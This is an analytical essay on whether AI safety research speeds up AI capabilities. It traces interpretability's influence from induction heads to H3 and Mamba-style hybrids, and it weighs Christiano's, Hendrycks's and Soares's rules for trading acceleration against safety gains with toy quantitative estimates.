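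Soares used two analogies to explain why such impractical work might still be dangerous. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, which shows how large the error could be but doesn't make the calculation faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, everyone should have them. His other analogy was probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought that a good theory of alignment could be of either kind, and that it might take many years to find out which. He added that the possibility of it being like probability theory matters less if deep learning is already close to AGI.

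The policy is not evidence that MIRI had already found something dangerous, because several of his reasons for it were unrelated to dangerous discoveries. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and few outsiders wanted them. Machine-learning researchers made no use of logical induction, which MIRI had published after checking that it was safe to release. MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they avoided ideas they hadn't yet judged harmless, and they reported thinking more freely when they agreed to keep a discussion private.

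Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outsiders. The longer it waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely somebody else would be to duplicate the work.

The research did not succeed. In December 2020, MIRI said that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the new directions to keep them as its main effort. In January 2024, it made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI has published little of the technical work, but there is no sign that the programme produced a practical alternative to gradient descent. Secrecy probably did little to delay AGI.

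In 2022, Soares still favoured more theoretical work on agency. He guessed that it would fail, but thought it worth trying as long as researchers didn't publish large advances that were especially likely to shorten timelines.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a human brain, decides what to publish case by case. When he has an idea that would be important if true, and that people would have to discover on the way to AGI, he keeps it to himself. If the idea is right, somebody else will publish it sooner or later, and he can then discuss it freely.

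Byrnes uses replaceability to excuse not publishing an idea, since the world will get it anyway, though people normally use the same argument to excuse publishing. Withholding the idea gains whatever time others need to rediscover it, but delays any safety work that depends on it. He finds these case-by-case decisions stressful and doesn't expect ever to know whether he made them correctly, but he prefers them to a blanket rule.

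### Where today's AI agents came from

If agent foundations had helped anyone build more capable AI, AI agents would be the obvious place to look for its influence. A modern AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions, chooses an action such as running a command, receives the result, and then chooses the next action, until it has finished.

The parts of this loop came mostly from ordinary capabilities research. Academics had worked out the basic methods of reinforcement learning by the early 1990s. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google introduced ReAct, which has a language model alternate between writing its reasoning and taking an action. Meta's Toolformer, from February 2023, learned when to call tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Developers later trained reasoning models on long tasks whose results a program could check. None of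 these methods uses logical induction, Cartesian frames or MIRI's work on decision theory.

Safety-motivated work did contribute in another way, through RLHF and research on truthfulness. These led to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and follow links, which OpenAI described in December 2021. WebGPT was one of the first language models to carry out a series of actions on a computer, and it did not draw on theories of agency. It had to collect references as it browsed so that people could check its answers more easily, and OpenAI trained it partly on human comparisons of its answers.

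An older theory of agency may have had more influence, through the people it inspired. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. AIXI gave Legg a precise picture of what general intelligence might be, but DeepMind's first famous agent, which learned to play Atari games, combined a neural network with a learning rule from 1989.

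AIXI stands outside the world it reasons about, whereas a real agent is part of its world and smaller than it. Much of MIRI's later work began from this problem. Companies have built useful agents without solving it, and a solution might explain a powerful agent's behaviour without helping anyone build one, as in Soares's comparison with interval arithmetic.

After more than a decade of public work, agent foundations has made no visible contribution to today's agents. The chance that any one result leads to a large advance is probably well below 1%, though a few dozen results are too few to tell whether it is below 1 in 6,700.

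### Induction heads and H3

Interpretability is a harder test, because researchers outside the safety community have used its findings to design new models.

Attention makes transformers good at language, but it is expensive. The model compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state space model avoids this by carrying forward a running memory of fixed size. In its simplest form,

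x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input at step i, x_i is the memory and y_i is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, and A determines how much of the old memory the model keeps. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but early state space models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

Interpretability research suggested a reason. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from Anthropic, describes a small mechanism inside transformers that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" appears again, the mechanism predicts "Dalloway". It needs two attention heads, which are units that pass information between words. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the first head labels each word with the word before it. The second, called the induction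 head, finds a word whose label matches the current word and copies it as the prediction.

Anthropic's researchers suggested that induction heads might account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They could intervene in small models and observe the effect, but they had only correlations for larger ones.

A few months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this hypothesis to test state space models. In one task, a model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In another, associative recall, it saw pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and had to give the number paired with a given letter. Two existing state space designs did badly. The researchers concluded that these designs struggled to remember what came after an event and to compare symbols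 at different positions.

They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One state space component stores the last few symbols, and another can hold a symbol for the rest of the sequence. H3 also multiplies signals together, so it can store a value only when the right key has just appeared and output it only when that key returns.

| Design | Special-marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
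|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

The task scores come from tiny two-layer models and the perplexities from models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On its own, H3 beat the better of the older designs by 3 points and nearly matched the transformer.

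The last two rows show a smaller contribution from interpretability. The older design had failed the special-marker task badly by itself, but once Fu and colleagues put two attention layers back in, it did almost as well as H3, because those layers supplied most of what it had been missing. The insight from induction heads improved a model without attention by 3 points and a hybrid by 0.2, and companies later adopted hybrids.

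H3 also took its associative recall task from a 2016 paper on neural network memory and its multiplication step from earlier work on more efficient forms of attention. A large part of the H3 paper describes a faster way to run state space models on modern chips, which has nothing to do with interpretability. But interpretability research did contribute to H3. According to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, researchers behind two recent capabilities papers confirmed that the work on induction heads had been a core motivation.

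*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which introduced H3's successor, Hyena, tested designs on a longer list of small tasks based partly on the same interpretability research, and found that designs ranked the same on these tasks as on real text. In models with fewer than 400 million parameters, Hyena performed as well as a GPT-style transformer while using about 20% less computation. If small tasks can predict which designs will work, researchers can discard bad ones without running large experiments, which could be more valuable than any one design.

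### Whether leading models have benefited

Dan Hendrycks, who had helped introduce the idea of capability externalities, was unimpressed by such cases. In the early 2023 discussion, he said he could not name a state-of-the-art model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research. He thought researchers should settle such questions by measuring safety and capabilities separately, as in his graph with Mazeika. Christiano thought interpretability's side effects were often well above zero, especially when the work revealed what a model was really doing.

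Interpretability had helped improve a leading image recogniser ten years earlier. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University visualised what the layers of AlexNet, the leading image recogniser, responded to. They saw that its first layers were missing some kinds of detail, changed the size and spacing of its filters, and beat its accuracy on ImageNet, the main benchmark. But they were trying to build better image recognisers, and few people were doing interpretability for safety at the time.

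Hendrycks's statement was closer to the truth for language models. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* judged that H3 and Hyena would probably not shorten timelines much and that their type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. A researcher replied that people had credited interpretability with advances before, but none had lasted as models grew.

That forecast now looks too confident. In December 2023, Tri Dao, one of the lead researchers on H3, and Albert Gu released Mamba, a state space model that selects what to keep in memory based on its input. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that induction heads directly influenced this feature. Other researchers built Gated DeltaNet by improving Mamba's successor, and *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B uses a hybrid design built around it. *Who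 Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites other hybrids from Nvidia and the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's 2022 paper therefore indirectly influenced some of the best open models of 2026.

The link from induction heads to hybrids is weak, because each step also had other sources. Since the 1990s, neural networks have used gates to control what they keep in memory. Gated DeltaNet takes its rule for overwriting old memories from a separate line of research. Other groups were also looking for substitutes for attention that need less compute, including RWKV, a volunteer project that began in 2021, and a Microsoft team that published RetNet in July 2023. With so many people looking, the work on induction heads probably brought good hybrids forward by months rather than years.

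Suppose that it brought hybrids forward by six months and that they make AI 10% more capable for the same money. AGI would then arrive about nine days sooner with a = 0.5, and no sooner under plain exponential growth. Both inputs are guesses, and the 10% may be too high for the companies closest to AGI. The leading American companies don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether their models are hybrids.

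Broader evidence suggests that a case like this is unusual. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) analysed citations among more than 185,000 papers and surveyed 138 language-processing researchers. It found that other researchers often cite interpretability work and consider it important to progress. But Orgad and colleagues point out that most of those citations are for a concept, and few are for a change to a model's training or architecture.

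Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to become more useful, including for improving performance. One of their examples is a 2025 robotics study that traced a robot's behaviour back to individual training demonstrations. The researchers removed the harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the data. But a recent benchmark found that ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often control language models better than interpretability methods do.

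Building models to be understandable from the start hasn't made them more capable so far. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that such models typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) finds that they are only slightly less capable, and that the gap did not grow as training compute rose a thousandfold. Even if the second paper is right, the method yields understandable models that are nearly as capable as ordinary ones, so its wider use would hardly bring AGI closer.

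Interpretability's past effect on capabilities may be a poor guide to its future effect if the field improves. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, wrote in the 2023 essay on publishing that the field had done little for either capabilities or alignment, mostly because it wasn't yet very good. He expected successful interpretability work to help both, and to help alignment more than most capabilities work would. Another contributor thought that reliable alignment might require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who could do that could probably make AI much more capable.

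The essay's example is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Understanding superposition might allow someone to design a model that needs a tenth of the computing power. If capability per dollar doubles every six months, a tenfold reduction in computing power equals about 20 months of progress, provided nobody else would have found it before AGI. A 1% chance of such a discovery would bring AGI about six days closer on average, nearly as much as the estimate for hybrids.

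However, capabilities researchers might not need the help. A commenter on the case study pointed out that if there are many easy ways to improve AI, one more may make little difference, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable. This argument applies the earlier point about replaceability to whole lines of research. It holds only for ordinary improvements, because nobody knows many ways to cut computing costs tenfold.

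### Ideas that nobody can check

Soares wrote in 2023 that interpretability researchers should keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. He suggested sharing it within a network of people who had promised not to use it to advance capabilities. If researchers follow this advice, the published record will consist mainly of ideas that someone judged safe to publish.

Withheld ideas matter more for predictions than for the estimate of past effects. An idea that never left MIRI's offices or Byrnes's notes has not sped anything up, so leaving it out of the history is correct. But outsiders can't tell whether researchers are good at recognising which ideas to withhold. If they are, anyone who judges the danger of future ideas from the published ones will underestimate it. If they aren't, they may have needlessly hidden years of harmless work.

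Secrecy inside companies makes past effects harder to estimate. An interpretability team might help colleagues find out why a training run is going badly, or show them which data to remove. The company would benefit immediately and would have no reason to publish. Anthropic has both a large interpretability team and some of the most capable models, so the largest effects of this kind could be ones that outsiders are poorly placed to see.

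Researchers could make some private ideas checkable by writing them down and publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, which proves the document existed by that date without revealing its contents. If someone else later publishes the same idea, the first researcher can release the document, and the gap between the two dates gives a lower limit on how long the world would have waited for the idea. A few dozen such cases would be better evidence than any of the guesses above. They would still miss the ideas that nobody else ever finds, which Soares's argument depends on.

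## Weighing the speed-up against the safety gained

If AGI is dangerous, even a small speed-up counts against a project. A project that brings AGI five minutes closer and does nothing for safety is therefore bad, but one that brings it a month closer could be well worth doing if it solved half of the safety problem.

### Replaceable benefits

Anyone who excuses a side effect because others would have caused it anyway has to accept that others might also have produced the benefit. A reader made this point in a comment on Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF, arguing that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by adding to capabilities if they would not have.

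Christiano answered that it matters when and how people do things. By the reader's logic, he said, scaling up language models would make no difference to AGI, since somebody would have done it eventually. He thought that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to get something done sooner. He also rejected the second half of the argument, because one still has to compare the harm with the good.

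Let D_s be the time until others would have supplied the safety benefit, and D_c the time until others would have supplied the capability gain. If having the safety benefit early is worth v per month, and having the capability early does harm h per month, the project's net value is

v · D_s − h · D_c

When both delays have the same length D, this becomes D(v − h). Replaceability then shrinks the benefit and the harm by the same factor, so it can make a harmful project less harmful but can't make it beneficial.

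The commercial and safety delays differ if a substitute for RLHF would have provided one benefit without the other. If imitation would have served companies nearly as well as RLHF, they would have got most of the commercial gain about four months later. But the more ambitious alignment methods Christiano had in mind also needed a way to learn from human judgements. If that would have taken 24 months to appear, the safety head start was six times as long as the commercial one. Christiano also thought it useful to steer companies towards a clean, flexible method, because a cruder one might give them no way to change what they reward a model for.

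Publishing safety research can also speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety. Suppose ten safety teams are studying the same mechanism inside a model, and one of them publishes an explanation of it along with a cheaper design based on it. Another team would have explained the mechanism within weeks, but the design might have taken years to find.

A growth model should also treat capabilities and safety the same way. If capabilities grow exponentially, an advance that somebody else would have made a year later usually doesn't change when AGI arrives. If safety knowledge grows in the same way, a safety result that comes a year early has no lasting effect either, unless AGI arrives during that year. Christiano wanted RLHF early so that people could start on the next problem. So getting a safety result early is most valuable when later work can't begin without it.

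### Christiano's rule

In the early 2023 discussion of capability externalities, Christiano proposed scoring a project by its safety progress minus X times its acceleration of AI, where X is the exchange rate between the two. He measured both in units of progress that take similar amounts of labour. A project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities scores 10 − X, and a project with 1 unit of safety and no capabilities scores 1. The first project is better if X is below 9.

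He gave a way to estimate the cost in a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. It multiplies three numbers:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He took 1% to 10%.
- B is how much they speed up capabilities when they ignore externalities, compared with working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the good of speeding up safety research by a month. He guessed 10, because other useful preparations for AI lose that month as well.

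The product is the harm as a fraction of the benefit. With his numbers, side effects cancel 1% to 10% of the value of safety research.

The exchange rate X is A times C. If 1,000 people work on safety and 100,000 on capabilities, one more safety researcher enlarges their field by a thousandth, and one more capabilities researcher enlarges theirs by a hundred-thousandth. One capabilities researcher therefore moves their field a hundredth as far as one safety researcher moves theirs. If a month of capabilities progress counts ten times as much as a month of safety progress, X is 0.1. If the safety share is 10% instead, X is 1. Both values are far below 9.

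Christiano said that many people in the safety community put B at about 100%, and at ten times that for good alignment work. The table shows how much this matters when C is 10.

| Safety researcher's contribution to capabilities | Harm as a share of benefit, A = 1% | Harm as a share of benefit, A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a capabilities researcher's | 1% | 10% |
| The same | 10% | 100% |
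| Ten times as much | 100% | 1,000% |

Barnes's argument about foresight in effect supports the lower rows. Christiano agreed that externalities would be a major consideration in those rows. His own figure was about 1%, because he thought research accounted for less than 30% of what shortens timelines and the rest included chips, trained people and experience with products.

He also guessed that staying out of 30% of safety topics to avoid externalities would set safety back at least two to four times as much as cutting all safety research by 30%. A crowding exponent of 0.3 gives a similar answer. If every topic loses 30% of its staff, output falls by 10% (0.7^0.3 ≈ 0.90). If all the original staff stay but crowd into 70% of the topics, output falls by 22% (0.7 × (1/0.7)^0.3 ≈ 0.78), assuming all topics are equally valuable. Giving up 22% of safety progress to avoid a 1% to 10% loss is a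 bad trade, unless side effects would have cancelled the whole benefit.

The rule can also count against a project. Another comment on the essay, from 2023, weighed whole companies and concluded that OpenAI was probably bad for safety, while Anthropic's expected impact looked good because it sped AI up much less and had a better case for being careful. Anthropic has since become one of the leading developers, so the first reason is much weaker now.

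### Hendrycks's rule

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to test first whether a method improves a safety measure, then whether it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet or scores in Atari games. They think a project should improve the balance between safety and capabilities. More cautious researchers should look for methods that leave general capabilities almost unchanged, because safety research should add to the safety that ordinary progress would bring anyway.

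In the 2023 discussion, Hendrycks accepted that the balance ultimately matters but thought it a poor guide for everyday decisions, because researchers are uncertain, compete with one another, and have strong incentives to find reasons for making models more capable. He thought a large safety field should therefore aim, explicitly and measurably, to avoid capability externalities. Otherwise the field's growth could simply bring powerful AI sooner. As an example, he said that the work of OpenAI's alignment team on InstructGPT had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier. Christiano objected that this treats a question of degree like a moral prohibition.

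Anomaly detection, one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples, is a case where the rules lead to different conclusions. An anomaly detector warns when a model's input is unlike its training data. One common score is the chance that the detector rates a random unusual image as stranger than a random ordinary one. More accurate image recognisers tend to score higher without any special effort, but Hendrycks and a co-author estimated elsewhere that even perfect accuracy on ImageNet would raise the score to only about 88%.

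In an invented example, an image recogniser has 76% accuracy and a detection score of 80%. As accuracy improves, the detection score rises in a straight line to 88%, gaining one point for every three points of accuracy. A researcher can retrain the model, which adds ten points of detection and three of accuracy, or build a separate detector, which adds four points of detection and leaves the model unchanged.

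Retraining beats the trend by nine points and the separate detector beats it by four, so both improve the balance. Under the more cautious version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice, the separate detector is the better choice because it adds nothing to accuracy. To apply Christiano's rule, suppose that one researcher normally needs a year to gain three points on either measure. Retraining then scores 3.33 − X and the detector scores 1.33, so retraining scores higher if X is below 2. This is true at Christiano's values of 0.1 to 1, but not for someone who thinks a lost month matters so much that X is 3.

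The researcher can measure the three points of accuracy, but no benchmark gives X, and an accuracy test doesn't capture any extra money a company earns because its product is more reliable. Hendrycks thought this commercial effect was very small compared with the effect of direct work on capabilities. He also thought the list of safe topics could change. In his view, if work on resisting hostile inputs became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would start working on it, and safety researchers should then move to something else.

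How strict the rule should be depends partly on how badly researchers judge their own projects. Conjecture thought researchers judge them very badly, because capabilities work brings money and prestige and any group can go ahead without asking the others. It wanted an overwhelming case before anyone deliberately advanced capabilities for the sake of alignment. Shah replied that this didn't match his experience at either place where he had worked on alignment. He thought many alignment researchers felt more pressure against advancing capabilities, including their peers' disapproval and their own discomfort at adding to a problem that could end humanity. Both pressures are real, and their strength surely varies between a university group and a company about to release a product.

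### Work that has to happen in order

Soares rejects the idea of accepting a little acceleration in exchange for a lot of safety. In *A note about differential technological development*, he argues that the scarcest resource is serial time, the calendar time that a sequence of steps takes when each depends on the one before. Adding people doesn't shorten that time.

In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel as separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves 24 years, and alignment fails even if the project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

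Soares thinks theoretical work is mostly serial, meaning its steps must happen one after another. A field may build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them, finds better ones, and this may have to happen several times. Studying how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people. He believes most researchers who advance capabilities a little to make more progress on alignment are leaving less time for serial work in exchange for progress on parallel work. He doesn't think a lack of parallel work is what is delaying alignment.

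Losing two years is fatal in the model only because it puts AGI exactly 26 years away. If AGI were 40 years away, the loss would do no harm, and if it were 20 years away, alignment would have failed anyway. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, bringing it two years closer raises the chance of running out of serial time by five percentage points. Bringing it five days closer raises that chance by about 0.03 points. A project that did so would still be worth doing if it raised the chance of finishing the parallel work in time by just 0.1 points. There is enough serial time in 62.5% of cases, so the gain would be about 0.06 points, which is more than the loss. Soares's argument is therefore very strong against a project that brings AGI years closer, but fairly weak against one that brings it only days closer.

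Christiano disagreed with Soares's claim that alignment research is serial and capabilities research parallel, and said Soares had offered no real evidence for it. One commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that all of his examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering often speeds up enormously in wartime. The reply was that nobody yet knows how to align an AGI even in principle, so engineers have no clear problem to divide among themselves. Another commenter asked whether building AGI also has serial steps. If it does, a safety project that helps only with the parallel part of capabilities work might not bring AGI any closer. The commenter suspected that Soares thinks few serial steps remain.

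A third commenter thought that effects on timelines often matter less than other effects, such as changing the attitudes of the people who will build AI. They thought the key variable was the time between understanding roughly how to build AGI and having a strong superintelligence, and that each doubling of that time might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future.

### Whether the useful work comes late

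Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous. He thought most of the safety community's work in 2023 was less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to that point. If a capability advance simply moves the field ahead, safety researchers lose time now, but the more valuable period near AGI stays the same length.

That makes early acceleration less harmful, but it also makes ordinary safety research done today less valuable. If work now is worth a tenth as much, each lost day does a tenth as much harm to the safety field, and the researcher who caused the loss also does a tenth as much good by working, so the ratio of harm to benefit stays the same. Only work that prepares for the later period keeps its full value, for example training people or building tools that they will use when better models exist.

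If a serial chain needs 25 years, losing a day this year does as much damage as losing one just before AGI. Soares also doubts that the last period will be long. He expects several groups to reach the same point at about the same time, key ideas to leak or appear in public, and excited people to persuade themselves that it is safe to continue.

AI systems that do research might ease the shortage of serial time. A single system that works 50 times as fast as a human could finish one of Soares's 25-year serial pieces in six months, while fifty copies of a human-speed researcher would still need the full 25 years. Shah writes in *rohinmshah's Shortform* that one background assumption in a paper on Google DeepMind's approach to safety is that AI-driven safety work could speed up to match AI-driven progress in capabilities. For that to work, the AI systems must already be trustworthy enough to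 do safety research, and somebody must assign them to it.

Steps that must be done in sequence could slow capabilities research too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a world in which AI has automated research. A soft limit on parallel work slows the resulting technological explosion, and a hard limit prevents it. AI systems might get around such limits by developing better judgement about which research to pursue. If both fields face similar limits, safety researchers have more time than Soares expects, but they fall behind if only capabilities research divides easily among millions of AI copies.

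### Many small effects

Conjecture called dismissing small accelerations "dangerous decision theory", and it was right that they add up. If 1,000 researchers each bring AGI an hour closer every year, together they bring it about six weeks closer every year.

The researchers' benefits add up as well. If each researcher causes the loss of one hour but also achieves safety progress worth ten lost hours, the group gains ten times what it loses, as each member does. Comparing the lost hour with a benefit avoids the mistake Conjecture describes, which is rounding that hour down to zero.

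When researchers can replace one another, adding up their individual effects doesn't give their combined effect. For example, two safety teams might be about to publish the same training method, which a company would otherwise publish a year later. If only one team gives up, the other still publishes on time, so each team's individual effect is zero. If both give up, the method arrives a year later. Adding the individual effects therefore misses the full year by which the safety community sped up the method.

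Adding up individual effects instead overstates the total when people's contributions depend on one another. Suppose a method comes a year early because one person had the idea and another had the skill to build it. Without either person, the full 12 months would be lost, so adding their effects gives 24 months, twice the true total. Christiano suspected this kind of double counting when Habryka attributed so much investment to ChatGPT.

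The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides an outcome so that the shares always add up to the total. One imagines the participants joining in every possible order, notes how much each adds on joining, and averages:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(those before i, with i) − v(those before i)]

Here v is the result that a given group achieves, which in the example is how many months early the method comes. A safety team adds 24 months if it joins first, 12 if only the company has already joined, and nothing if the other team has. Its average over the six possible orders of joining is 10 months. The company adds 12 months if it joins first and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4.

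| Who drops out | How much later the method arrives | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| One safety team | 0 months | 10 months |
| Both safety teams | 12 months | 20 months |
| The company | 0 months | 4 months |
| All three | 24 months | 24 months |

A team deciding alone, when the other team is certain to go ahead, should use the figure of zero months. A funder deciding whether to support both teams should use 12 months, as should a community choosing a norm that both will follow, and perhaps even a single team that expects the other to reason exactly as it does. The Shapley value is unsuitable for either kind of decision because it credits the two teams with 20 months in total, although the world would lose only 12 without them. It is better suited to dividing praise or blame, but the result depends on who counts as a participant. If the company is treated as part of the background instead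 of as a participant, each team's credit falls from 10 months to 6.

Researchers have to use the same method to count the safety benefit as the acceleration. The two teams would be cheating if each counted the acceleration as zero, because the other team would have caused it anyway, but still claimed the full safety benefit.

### One researcher's year

The estimate below is for a researcher who spends a year training language models to admit when they are unsure. It uses Christiano's A, B and C and adds a fourth input, the capability head start divided by the safety head start. All the values are guesses. The last column shows how the harm, as a share of the benefit, changes when one input varies and the others keep their middle values.

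| Input | Low | Middle | High | Harm as a share of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers per capabilities researcher (A) | 1% | 3% | 10% | 2% to 20% |
| Contribution to capabilities, relative to a capabilities researcher (B) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.5% to 90% |
| Harm of a month's acceleration, relative to a month's gain in safety research (C) | 5 | 10 | 30 | 3% to 18% |
| Capability head start divided by safety head start | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1.5% to 12% |
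| All four together | 0.06% | 6% | 1,800% | |

The middle case has 1,000 safety researchers, about 33,000 capabilities researchers and a crowding exponent of 0.3 in both fields. One year of the researcher's work then brings AGI at most about a minute closer and moves safety research about 158 minutes ahead. Losing a minute before AGI is as bad as losing ten minutes of safety research, so the speed-up cancels at most about ten of those 158 minutes. Rediscovery shrinks both the speed-up and the safety gain, by the same proportion if the head starts are equal.

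Under all the high-end assumptions, including a field of only 10,000 capabilities researchers, one safety researcher's year of work brings AGI up to 47 minutes closer and does 18 times as much harm as good. Under the low-end assumptions, the harm is too small to influence any decision.

The result depends most on how much the researcher contributes to capabilities. Varying this input over its range changes the result sixty-fold, compared with tenfold or less for each of the others. With the other inputs at their middle values, the researcher does more harm than good only if they contribute more than 3.3 times as much to capabilities as someone who works on capabilities full-time. With the other inputs at their high values, that threshold drops to about 0.17 times, so the researcher does more harm than good even at the middle guess of 0.2.

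These percentages assume that the project is as useful for safety as the average one. If it is a third as useful, they triple, and if it is useless, it has no safety benefit to offset the harm. Christiano thought that people who call a safety project harmful usually just doubt that it works. In that case they should argue about whether it works, since a useless project wastes a year even if it has no side effects.

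Most of the project's expected contribution to capabilities may also come from a very unlikely event. If the project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing something worth 3,000 years of ordinary capabilities research, that chance adds 3 years to the average. This raises the middle estimate from 0.2 to 3.2 years, close to the point where harm equals benefit. A researcher who counts this possibility should also count the chance of an equally rare breakthrough in safety.
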